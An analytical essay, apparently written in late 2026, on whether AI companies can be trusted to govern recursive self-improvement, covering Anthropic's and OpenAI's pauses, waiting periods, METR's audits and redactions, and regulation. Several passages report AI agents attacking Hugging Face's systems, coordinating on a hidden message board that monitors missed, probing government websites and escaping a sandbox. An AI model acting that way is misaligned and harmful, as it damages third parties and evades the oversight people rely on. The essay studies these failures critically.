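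So good practice does spread, and it can start at either company. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company needn't be in the lead for this to work, although he thinks a leader has more influence. That weakens the case for being in front, which he admits has a drawback: "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Nobody knows how much risk the extra competition adds, but it could cancel the benefit. Suppose a careless company would reach superintelligence with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a careful one with a 10% chance. If a careful company joins the race and has an even chance of getting there first, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if the extra competition leaves everyone less time and adds five percentage points to both figures, the overall risk returns to 20%. Amodei believes Anthropic's record, including the revenue it has given up, vindicates the strategy. But nobody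 can tell from that record how fast the other companies would have moved without Anthropic, so it can't settle whether the strategy reduced the risk.

### Safety research needs something to study

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet deceive or hack to any significant degree. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI made the related argument that if developers release weaker systems first, they and the public can learn from small mistakes, and nobody has to get the most powerful system right on the first attempt.

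These are good reasons to give safety researchers access to frontier models, but outside researchers could have that access without running a company that builds them. Safety research also doesn't always require stronger models. In Anthropic's study of ten known alignment problems, the agents ran on a frontier model but tested their methods on a small open one.

Amodei now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" for this research. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He is therefore using an argument that once favoured pressing ahead to support slowing down.

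### Slow legislatures and foreign rivals

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei argues that governments move too slowly to keep up with AI. He notes that models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act. He also thinks early laws would probably have missed the most important risks, because nobody knew what form those risks would take. Anthropic therefore supported laws, such as California's SB 53, that make developers disclose their tests and report serious incidents.

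Slow legislatures give companies a reason to act before laws are passed, but not to keep control of the decision afterwards. Amodei doesn't claim otherwise. By June he wanted binding rules modelled on aviation, and in November he wrote, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The companies could also help the law keep up by developing AI more slowly.

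Both companies give foreign rivals as their reason for not simply stopping. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) describes a newspaper article in which Altman called control of AI the urgent question of our time and wanted "democratic AI" to prevail over "authoritarian AI". Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

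This counts against a halt by American companies alone. The objection would disappear if China stopped too, and Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would then support an indefinite pause. Both men think the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. However, China's government may not see those precautions as neutral. Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026) reports that Chinese state media described Amodei's September plan as a disguised attempt to hold back China's technology.

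### The benefits, and who gets to provide them

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he has reason to take the harm of delay seriously. OpenAI also thinks the possible benefits are too great for society to stop development forever.

However, a drug discovered by AI would help patients whether people or AI had trained the model that found it. The benefits are a reason to pursue full RSI only if research under human direction would bring the cures much later. Amodei is asking for some delay, so he evidently thinks it is worthwhile.

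OpenAI has written that "no one company or oligopoly" should control the economy or the basic architecture of human society, and Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the company as saying it wants a competitive industry in which many companies can succeed. SiliconANGLE reports that Altman also fears that people who are frightened of losing control to AI will give up too much liberty for safety. Having many companies spreads power but keeps the race going, so both Altman and Amodei want common rules that would stop a cautious company from falling behind.

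### The promises of September

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that companies host embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He stressed that slowing down would not mean halting training.

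Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors with access like an employee's. They check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its models and training process. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October, Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR. Evaluators can help by checking companies' promises to slow down, since a company has little reason to trust a rival's promise that nobody can check, but they don't slow a loop down by themselves. Mowshowitz says the access so far falls short of an employee's, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

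On 21 September, OpenAI stated in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* that nobody should pursue fully autonomous RSI "unless and until it can be done safely". It added that the decision must depend on human control and "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. These conditions apply only to fully autonomous RSI. The same statement lists an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's main goals, along with finding ways for people to remain part of the loop. OpenAI also asked for international standards, but Exame reports that these would not require approval before a model's release.

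### Pauses and delays

OpenAI had already paused some of its work in August. For two weeks it stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

In September, OpenAI went further and paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to keep it isolated. The pause also covered running those models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This restricts self-improvement more directly than pausing training alone. If agents can keep designing and running small experiments while training is paused, the company will have a stock of new ideas ready when training resumes.

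Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and promised a longer delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

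It also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. These measures affect a self-improvement loop differently. Delaying internal deployment keeps a better model out of the company's own research, at least in part. Pausing general release doesn't, and if internal use continues, it widens the gap between the company's models and those available to everyone else. Delaying pretraining has an intermediate effect, because a company can still improve its existing models through reinforcement learning and better harnesses.

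### A shared ceiling on capability

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become. He would base these partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI tracks its logarithm. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

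$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* gives the values at which OpenAI noticed new abilities. A lower value means better predictions. The middle column converts the values into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI's models could do |
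|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

Pachocki expects further surprises in the last range. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He thinks there is little time, because AI could help produce many rapid advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027".

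OpenAI's log-perplexity had already fallen much faster in 2026. The company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Both findings could be correct, since they concern different companies and the index METR used also reflects gains from reinforcement learning.

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Davidmanheim, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. If the first scores 0.80 per token, the second scores 0.64 and appears to have passed Pachocki's next range. Dividing by the number of characters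 instead of tokens would fix this, but companies also test their models on different texts.

A harder problem is that a model can become far more capable without its perplexity changing. Mint's *Explained* lists this among the weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledges, with step-by-step reasoning as the main example. A company could therefore stop at the limit and keep improving its models in other ways, including at research. Kaplan calls the measure an excellent research tool but thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks.

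Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. They said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They want limits that loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, with developers showing that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that they don't say where to set that limit, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if a company didn't.

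Amodei published his second essay the same day. In *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), the blogger Manton Reece sees him as more concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman as more concerned with how much smarter than people it becomes. If only capability were capped, companies could still race to reach the cap, and limiting only the pace would still let them eventually make AI as capable as they liked. OpenAI once favoured limiting the pace too, suggesting in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world could agree to restrict how much frontier capability grows each year.

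### How a waiting period works

Anthropic has adopted a small speed limit of its own, which Amodei calls an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei recommends that the law require all frontier developers to wait much longer, initially 60 to 90 days. Reuters sees the difference between the two waiting periods as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

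Suppose a company takes 60 days to build each model when it can use the latest one from the start. If it had to wait before using the latest model, and all research stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 74 days and a 75-day wait to 135 days.

But the company can keep using its previous model while it waits for the new one. Suppose the previous model would need 90 days to do the whole job. In a 14-day wait, it does about 16% of the work and the new model does the rest in about 51 days, so the cycle takes about 65 days instead of 74. In a 75-day wait, the previous model does five-sixths of the work and the new one finishes in ten days.

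| Waiting period | Cycle if research stops | Models a year | Cycle if the previous model carries on | Models a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 6.1 | 60 days | 6.1 |
| 14 days | 74 days | 4.9 | 65 days | 5.6 |
| 75 days | 135 days | 2.7 | 85 days | 4.3 |

If a new model does research $g$ times as fast as the previous one, a wait of $w$ days adds

$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{g}\right)$$

days to the cycle, as long as the previous model doesn't finish the job first. In the table $g$ is 1.5, so 14 days of waiting cost fewer than five. If the new model were four times as fast, they would cost more than ten. The rule therefore has little effect while each model is only slightly better than the last, and a larger one when the loop is making big jumps.

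It also sets a minimum time between generations, because no model can help build another until 14 days after its training ends. A chain in which each model helps build the next can therefore have at most 26 steps a year, or four with a 75-day wait. Ord showed that such a minimum rules out infinite growth but not explosive growth.

Anthropic's pledge still lets the company use a new model for safety and security research from the first day, though this research could also improve capability, for example by producing a better way to grade answers. The pledge covers only models that advance the frontier. The wait ends after 14 days whatever reviewers have found, unless Anthropic extends it.

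The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the promise extremely inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations would take AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days, on his generous assumption that no progress happens during the waits. If the previous model carried on as in the table, the delay would be only 28 days.

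He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He argues, as the outsiders in the Prisoner's Dilemma would, that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

In the passage that Reece quotes, Amodei's main defense of the 14 days is that they prevent the tightest version of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next, and give researchers more time to study the new model. This is a better argument than postponing superintelligence, because a guaranteed 14 days would be far more than the four and a half that reviewers might get if progress became ten times as fast. The value of the wait depends on whether two weeks are enough to find a serious flaw, and on whether the company acts on what it finds.

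### Those who want no slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need to slow down together. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he cited Meta's decision to hold back its own model. This shows that a company can delay a launch without an agreement, but the delay doesn't necessarily slow its internal research. OpenAI's experience suggests that acting alone also puts a company at a disadvantage. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and complains that it doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

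In June 2025, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia attacked the idea that AI should be left to a few careful builders. He told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had claimed this. Huang argued that people who want safe AI should develop it in the open, where others can check it. Openness would address the complaint about secrecy, but if companies published their best models, anyone with enough chips could use them to run a self-improvement loop, and a waiting period at one company would not prevent it. Nvidia also has a financial interest in avoiding a slowdown, because it sells the chips that would be left idle.

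President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On this view, the country can rely on the judgement of whoever holds the office, which offers little reassurance to people who worry about concentrated power. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

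The same day, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) and Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might discover that a company was ignoring its own controls. But controls, audits and committees don't limit how fast or how far self-improvement can go, so a company could have all three and still run a self-improvement loop as fast as its chips allowed.

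## Whether the companies' claims can be checked and their promises hold

Auditors and embedded evaluators restrain a company only if their findings reach outsiders, and promises restrain it only if the company keeps them even when that hurts its business. By December 2026 there was a short record on both. Most of it came from Anthropic, which had let outsiders see more than its competitors had and so had given them more to criticise.

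### What METR was allowed to publish

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Before the report came out on 5 November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including its estimate that progress was about twice as fast as before. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

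Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR wrote in a passage that Brinsa quotes. This reliance matters more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. A second team with the same documents might have reached a different figure.

In the post that ETV Bharat printed, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

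That is a good reason to hide techniques from competitors, but not from everyone. Anthropic could show the full report to a second evaluator or a government agency on the same confidential terms as METR, and it could promise to release the redacted passages once the techniques are out of date. Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress subpoena the report.

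Companies would also redact much the same material for commercial secrecy as for safety, so outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. Later in November, Anthropic published its own record of how its models had improved, but only after OpenAI had published one, so some information evidently becomes less sensitive once a rival has published something similar.

### Two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

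Anthropic publishes risk reports that set out how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. METR has reviewed the part about automated research in two of these reports. Both times it agreed that a catastrophe was unlikely but found fault with how Anthropic had made or presented the case.

In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had surveyed its own employees about how they used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. It added that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted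 one missing answer as a "no".

Small surveys can rule out very little. If 20 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't do their job, as many as 14% of the whole staff could still think it can, because a sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in twenty. METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research before automating it completely.

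On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about the risk. METR accepted it because its own tests had since found Opus 4.6 incapable of research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version of the report, and wrote an updated review to cover the changes.

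The dispute over the August report is more serious. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the version that METR read privately. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

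If the central estimate was 1.95 and the standard error 0.3, there would be a 43% chance that the true figure was above two. Anthropic's belief that it had probably overestimated would lower that chance somewhat, but a reader who saw "not yet" would have assumed the chance was close to zero.

The wording matters because a doubling is one of the ways to cross the threshold in Anthropic's policy. In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Crossing it is an early warning, meant to leave time to prepare, but METR's review appeared 113 days after 15 July. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made more progress in that time than it used to make in seven months.

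The August report also contains findings that a company trying only to reassure people would have left out. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of all 186 pages, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also gave a less favourable assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a gap in its classifiers (automated filters) that it had missed for eleven months. And it became less confident that the risk from automated research was low, because models had reached the top of its best tests.

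### How independent an evaluator can be

METR takes no fee for its assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens to run them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. The dependence on access is probably a bigger problem than the tokens. METR can't study the models without it, and a company that disliked one review could refuse to take part in the next. This gives METR a reason to be tactful that a bank inspector, who doesn't need to be invited back, doesn't have. There is no sign that this has softened METR's findings, and both reviews of the sections on automated research were critical.

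The terms of METR's work have varied considerably. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic provided only its internal report and kept the right to block publication. METR had far more access for its study of acceleration, though Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. The third arrangement in the table is the embedded evaluation that Amodei promised in September.

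| METR's work | What METR sees | Anthropic's rights | How Anthropic used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Veto, or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes in wording |
| Acceleration study, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact any non-public information | Redacted most of the most informative evidence |
| Embedded evaluation, announced October 2026 | Roughly what its own risk assessors see | Require narrowly defined redactions, but no veto | Too early to tell |

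Anthropic had the most power over the October review but barely used it. The review was fairly light and based on a single document, so it probably contained little that a competitor would want. METR (2025) had earlier judged the redactions in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models to be justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also found that almost none of its conclusions depended on further redacted material. The dispute arose once METR began to study what makes research faster, which is both an AI company's most valuable secret and the main thing outsiders need to know about a self-improvement loop.

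A veto can distort the public record even if a company seldom uses it. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, five favourable and five critical, and companies block four of the critical ones. The public sees five favourable reviews and one critical one, all accurate. A public list of every review the evaluators began would show that four were missing.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture remain off limits. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers. Excluding architecture is understandable, but a new architecture could cause a jump in capability, and METR might then see the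 jump without being able to examine its cause.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. It is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in that tier while it reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio broader rights after that review, which gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic while reviewing its work.

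Reuters had also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, though someone familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open during them. METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about limits on access. Those changes would help, but the companies would still choose their own reviewers, which also worries experts. Amodei's comparison with bank supervision is more accurate about reviewers' access than about how they are chosen, because banks can't choose their supervisors.

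Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but did not use it, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### How the promise to pause changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stronger safeguards at more dangerous levels. If Anthropic became able to build a model before it had the safeguards for that model's level, it would pause training or delay release. Later versions added that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without comparable protection.

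Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and everyone might be less safe.

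Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its promise to pause, that rivals would keep going, follows the logic of the Prisoner's Dilemma and may well be correct. But Anthropic knew about competition in 2023. A promise to pause is useful mainly because it would hold when rivals kept going, so withdrawing it for that reason removes most of its value. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

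The new condition is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose a lead of six months counts as significant. If two companies are three months apart, neither has to pause. If one is nine months ahead, it would pause for at most three months before its lead was no longer significant. Companies also use their best models internally before releasing them, so no company knows how far ahead it is, and each can always find a reason to think a rival is close behind.

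Anthropic replaced the promise mostly with a duty to explain. It publishes a roadmap of planned safety work and a risk report every three to six months, and senior executives, the board and the trust must approve big advances in capability. It also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the law should require of every developer. Mowshowitz calls the new policy a plan of action, not a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. So far the company has kept to its timetable for risk reports, publishing one in February and another in August.

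Anthropic had dropped another promise before it dropped the promise to pause. In 2023 it said it would define the safeguards and tests for ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without having fully done so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the policy lacked the detailed tests to warn of them that the company had originally promised. Anthropic disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its list of policy versions, where few people would have looked.

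Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists further changes between February and August, including a new threshold for automated research and new rules on redactions and on reviews of risk reports. Some of these changes were surely necessary, since a threshold is useless if it depends on tests that every new model passes. But Anthropic rewrote the automated research threshold only months before announcing that it had reached it, and nobody outside the company had to approve the new wording.

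According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic planned that by the time it reached the threshold, it would have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and would be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. The announcement in the filing of 10 November means that both measures are now due, and METR's embedded staff are in a position to check whether Anthropic has carried them out.

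### When the victim finds out first

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after that disclosure, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

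METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI believed that these agents were isolated from one another. So many messages should have been easy to notice, so this looks like a failure of monitoring. A nine-day delay is also long by the standards of a fast self-improvement loop. Anthropic's new waiting period lasts only 14 days, so if a company took nine days to notice what a new model had done on the first day, most of the wait would be over.

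OpenAI's account of the attack was unusually full. METR and Redwood Research published their own reports the same day, about six weeks after the attack, and the findings were embarrassing. A public account can wait a few weeks if that makes it more accurate, but Hugging Face needed to know immediately who had got in so that it could close off access and check what had changed. Even OpenAI could not have told it who that was until a week after the attack began.

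In a second disclosure, in late September, OpenAI revealed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer, and within hours it paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press linked the pause to those incidents, but the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI attributed it to the sandbox escape of 20 September. If outsiders can't tell which failure led a company to pause training, they can't judge whether it has fixed that failure before it resumes.

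The law does little about delays in disclosing incidents. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the period starts only when the company discovers the incident, and the law defines such incidents narrowly. The report also goes to the state, not to the organisation whose systems an AI agent has entered.

### Checking the charges against Anthropic

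The Future of Life Institute published a list of accusations on 18 November, along with links to evidence. They vary in quality.

The institute's strongest charge, that Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause unsafe development, is accurate. Its claim that Anthropic also removed "key tripwires" for recursive self-improvement is harder to assess. Anthropic's policy still has a threshold for accelerated research, which the company has said it crossed, but the policy no longer requires the company to stop if its safeguards aren't ready.

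The institute also says that Anthropic refused to support a California safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions. This claim is broadly fair. The bill was SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. At Anthropic's suggestion, legislators removed the attorney general's power to sue a developer for negligent safety practices before any disaster. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Companies often bargain over bills this way, and Anthropic later supported SB 53, but the power it objected to in SB 1047 was the one that could have prevented harm.

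Other charges go beyond the evidence. The institute claims that Anthropic "has spent years telling the world to slow down", but it cites only Amodei's essay of September 2026 and a 2023 warning that using AI in AI research could speed up the danger. Warning of a danger is different from calling for a slowdown, and Amodei wrote in his essay that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023.

The institute quotes a leaked 2023 presentation to investors about a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" as evidence that Anthropic was working towards RSI all along. TechCrunch, which reported on the presentation at the time, linked the phrase to constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. That is self-improvement only in the widest sense, so the presentation is better evidence of commercial ambition than of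 a plan to achieve RSI.

Anthropic's boast to investors is in its prospectus, which anyone can read, and the same prospectus contains the warnings. Tegmark is therefore wrong to call the boast private, though one can still think it reckless to publish both.

The institute quoted Anthropic's filing of 2 November, which the company had replaced eight days before the institute published its list.

### Bad faith, weak capacity and pressure

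A broken promise or a misleading report can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

The August report gives the best grounds for suspecting bad faith. Anthropic's public wording was more reassuring than its private view about the number that its policy made important. But Anthropic gave METR the private version and let METR publish the comparison, which a company trying to deceive people would be unlikely to do. My guess is that the company chose the most reassuring phrase that was still literally true, as companies often do.

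The remedy for that is to penalize misleading statements. Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence that this works. Securities law makes a company liable for misleading investors, and within about two weeks Anthropic's filings went from a general warning to a statement that it had met the threshold. Liability may not be the whole explanation, because the METR report came out during the same two weeks. But the change was much faster than any in Anthropic's voluntary reports.

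Weak monitoring explains the Hugging Face attack and the classifier gap better than dishonesty does. OpenAI had nothing to gain from agents that attacked another company, and Anthropic reported its own eleven-month failure. Fines for dishonesty wouldn't have helped the companies find either problem sooner. Better monitoring might have helped, as might more staff to follow up on alerts, outside tests of the monitors, and a deadline for telling anyone whose systems an agent has entered. If a company can't meet those requirements at its present speed, it needs to run fewer agents until it can.

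Competition explains the change to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Exposing that reason achieves little because Anthropic gave it openly. Replacing the executives with more honest ones would not help much either, because they would face the same rivals. A company could keep a promise to pause without falling behind only if a rule bound its competitors too.

These causes reinforce one another. A company under pressure spends less on monitoring, so it learns less about its own models, and that uncertainty gives it more room to choose wording that suits it. This makes bad faith hard to prove in any single case. It also means that a rule that relieves the pressure might do more to make companies honest than a rule that requires honesty.

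### What would justify more trust

Some companies have kept safety measures that slowed them down. OpenAI went through with its September pause while its rivals carried on, and Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run although its policy no longer required the delay. These actions are stronger evidence of a commitment to safety than a published principle, because a company that cared only about winning would have been less likely to take them.

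We can roughly estimate how much more by assuming that some companies keep 95% of their costly promises, others keep 60%, and an outsider initially thinks a given company is equally likely to be either kind.

| Record of costly promises | Chance that the company is the reliable kind |
|---|---|
| None yet | 50% |
| One kept | 61% |
| Five kept | 91% |
| Five kept, one broken | 55% |

One broken promise almost cancels out five kept ones. The table should leave out promises that require no sacrifice, since both kinds of company would keep them. The figures are invented, but they show why a couple of pauses in one autumn can't yet outweigh the change in February, and why a few more years of good conduct could.

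The companies' record would be more convincing if they fixed their promises in advance and let someone else judge whether they kept them. Anthropic has promised to extend its pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied by January. That promise would be stronger if Anthropic published now the conditions that would satisfy it, and METR decided whether they had been met. A threshold would also be more credible if Anthropic needed an outside reviewer's agreement to change it, rather than being free to change it as a model approaches it.

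The most useful evidence outsiders can check is how well a company's public statements match what its evaluators find in private. If several risk reports in a row contained the same estimates in their public and private versions, readers could put more trust in the parts they can't see. It would help even more if a second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the company, read METR's redacted evidence and reached similar conclusions. A company that regularly discovered its agents' break-ins before the victims did, and told the victims the same day, would also give good evidence of its competence.

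## Who could decide instead

Companies have reasons to start a self-improvement loop too early, but others would not necessarily decide better. A government could misjudge the danger just as badly, and an international body might never agree on anything. The same questions apply to each alternative: who would decide, what others would check, who could say no, and how it would fail.

| Arrangement | Who decides to start | What others check | Who can say no | How it could fail |
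|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated firms | Each company | Its models, safeguards and risk assessments | A regulator or court | The regulator depends on evidence and rules that come from the companies |
| Government project | A head of government | Whatever the government lets others see | A legislature or court, if it knows enough | Leaders use the system to keep power |
| International limit | States, below an agreed ceiling | How many chips exist and what they are doing | Inspectors or other states | A state cheats or never signs |
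| Prohibition until proof of safety | Nobody, at first | Evidence of safety, and signs of secret work | Whoever judges the evidence | Secret projects, or a ban that never ends |
| Open models | Anyone with enough chips | Anything outsiders choose to test | Nobody | One user makes a mistake |

### Laws that make companies report

California's SB 53 comes closest to covering recursive self-improvement itself. Large developers must send the state summaries of internal risks and publish how they guard against a model evading human oversight while they use it internally. The law also protects whistleblowers, a provision that The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* lists among the bill's main points. This protection could matter a great deal, since employees would probably be the first to notice that people had stopped directing the research.

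Under SB 53, the state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of what Anthropic is worth. It can't order anyone to stop using a model. A company that reported a very dangerous loop and kept running it would have met its duty to report. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

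New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It largely follows California's approach, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's 15 days. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists Illinois's SB 315 with the other two as a transparency bill that Anthropic supported. Laws like these let people see more of a self-improvement loop but don't require anyone to approve it.

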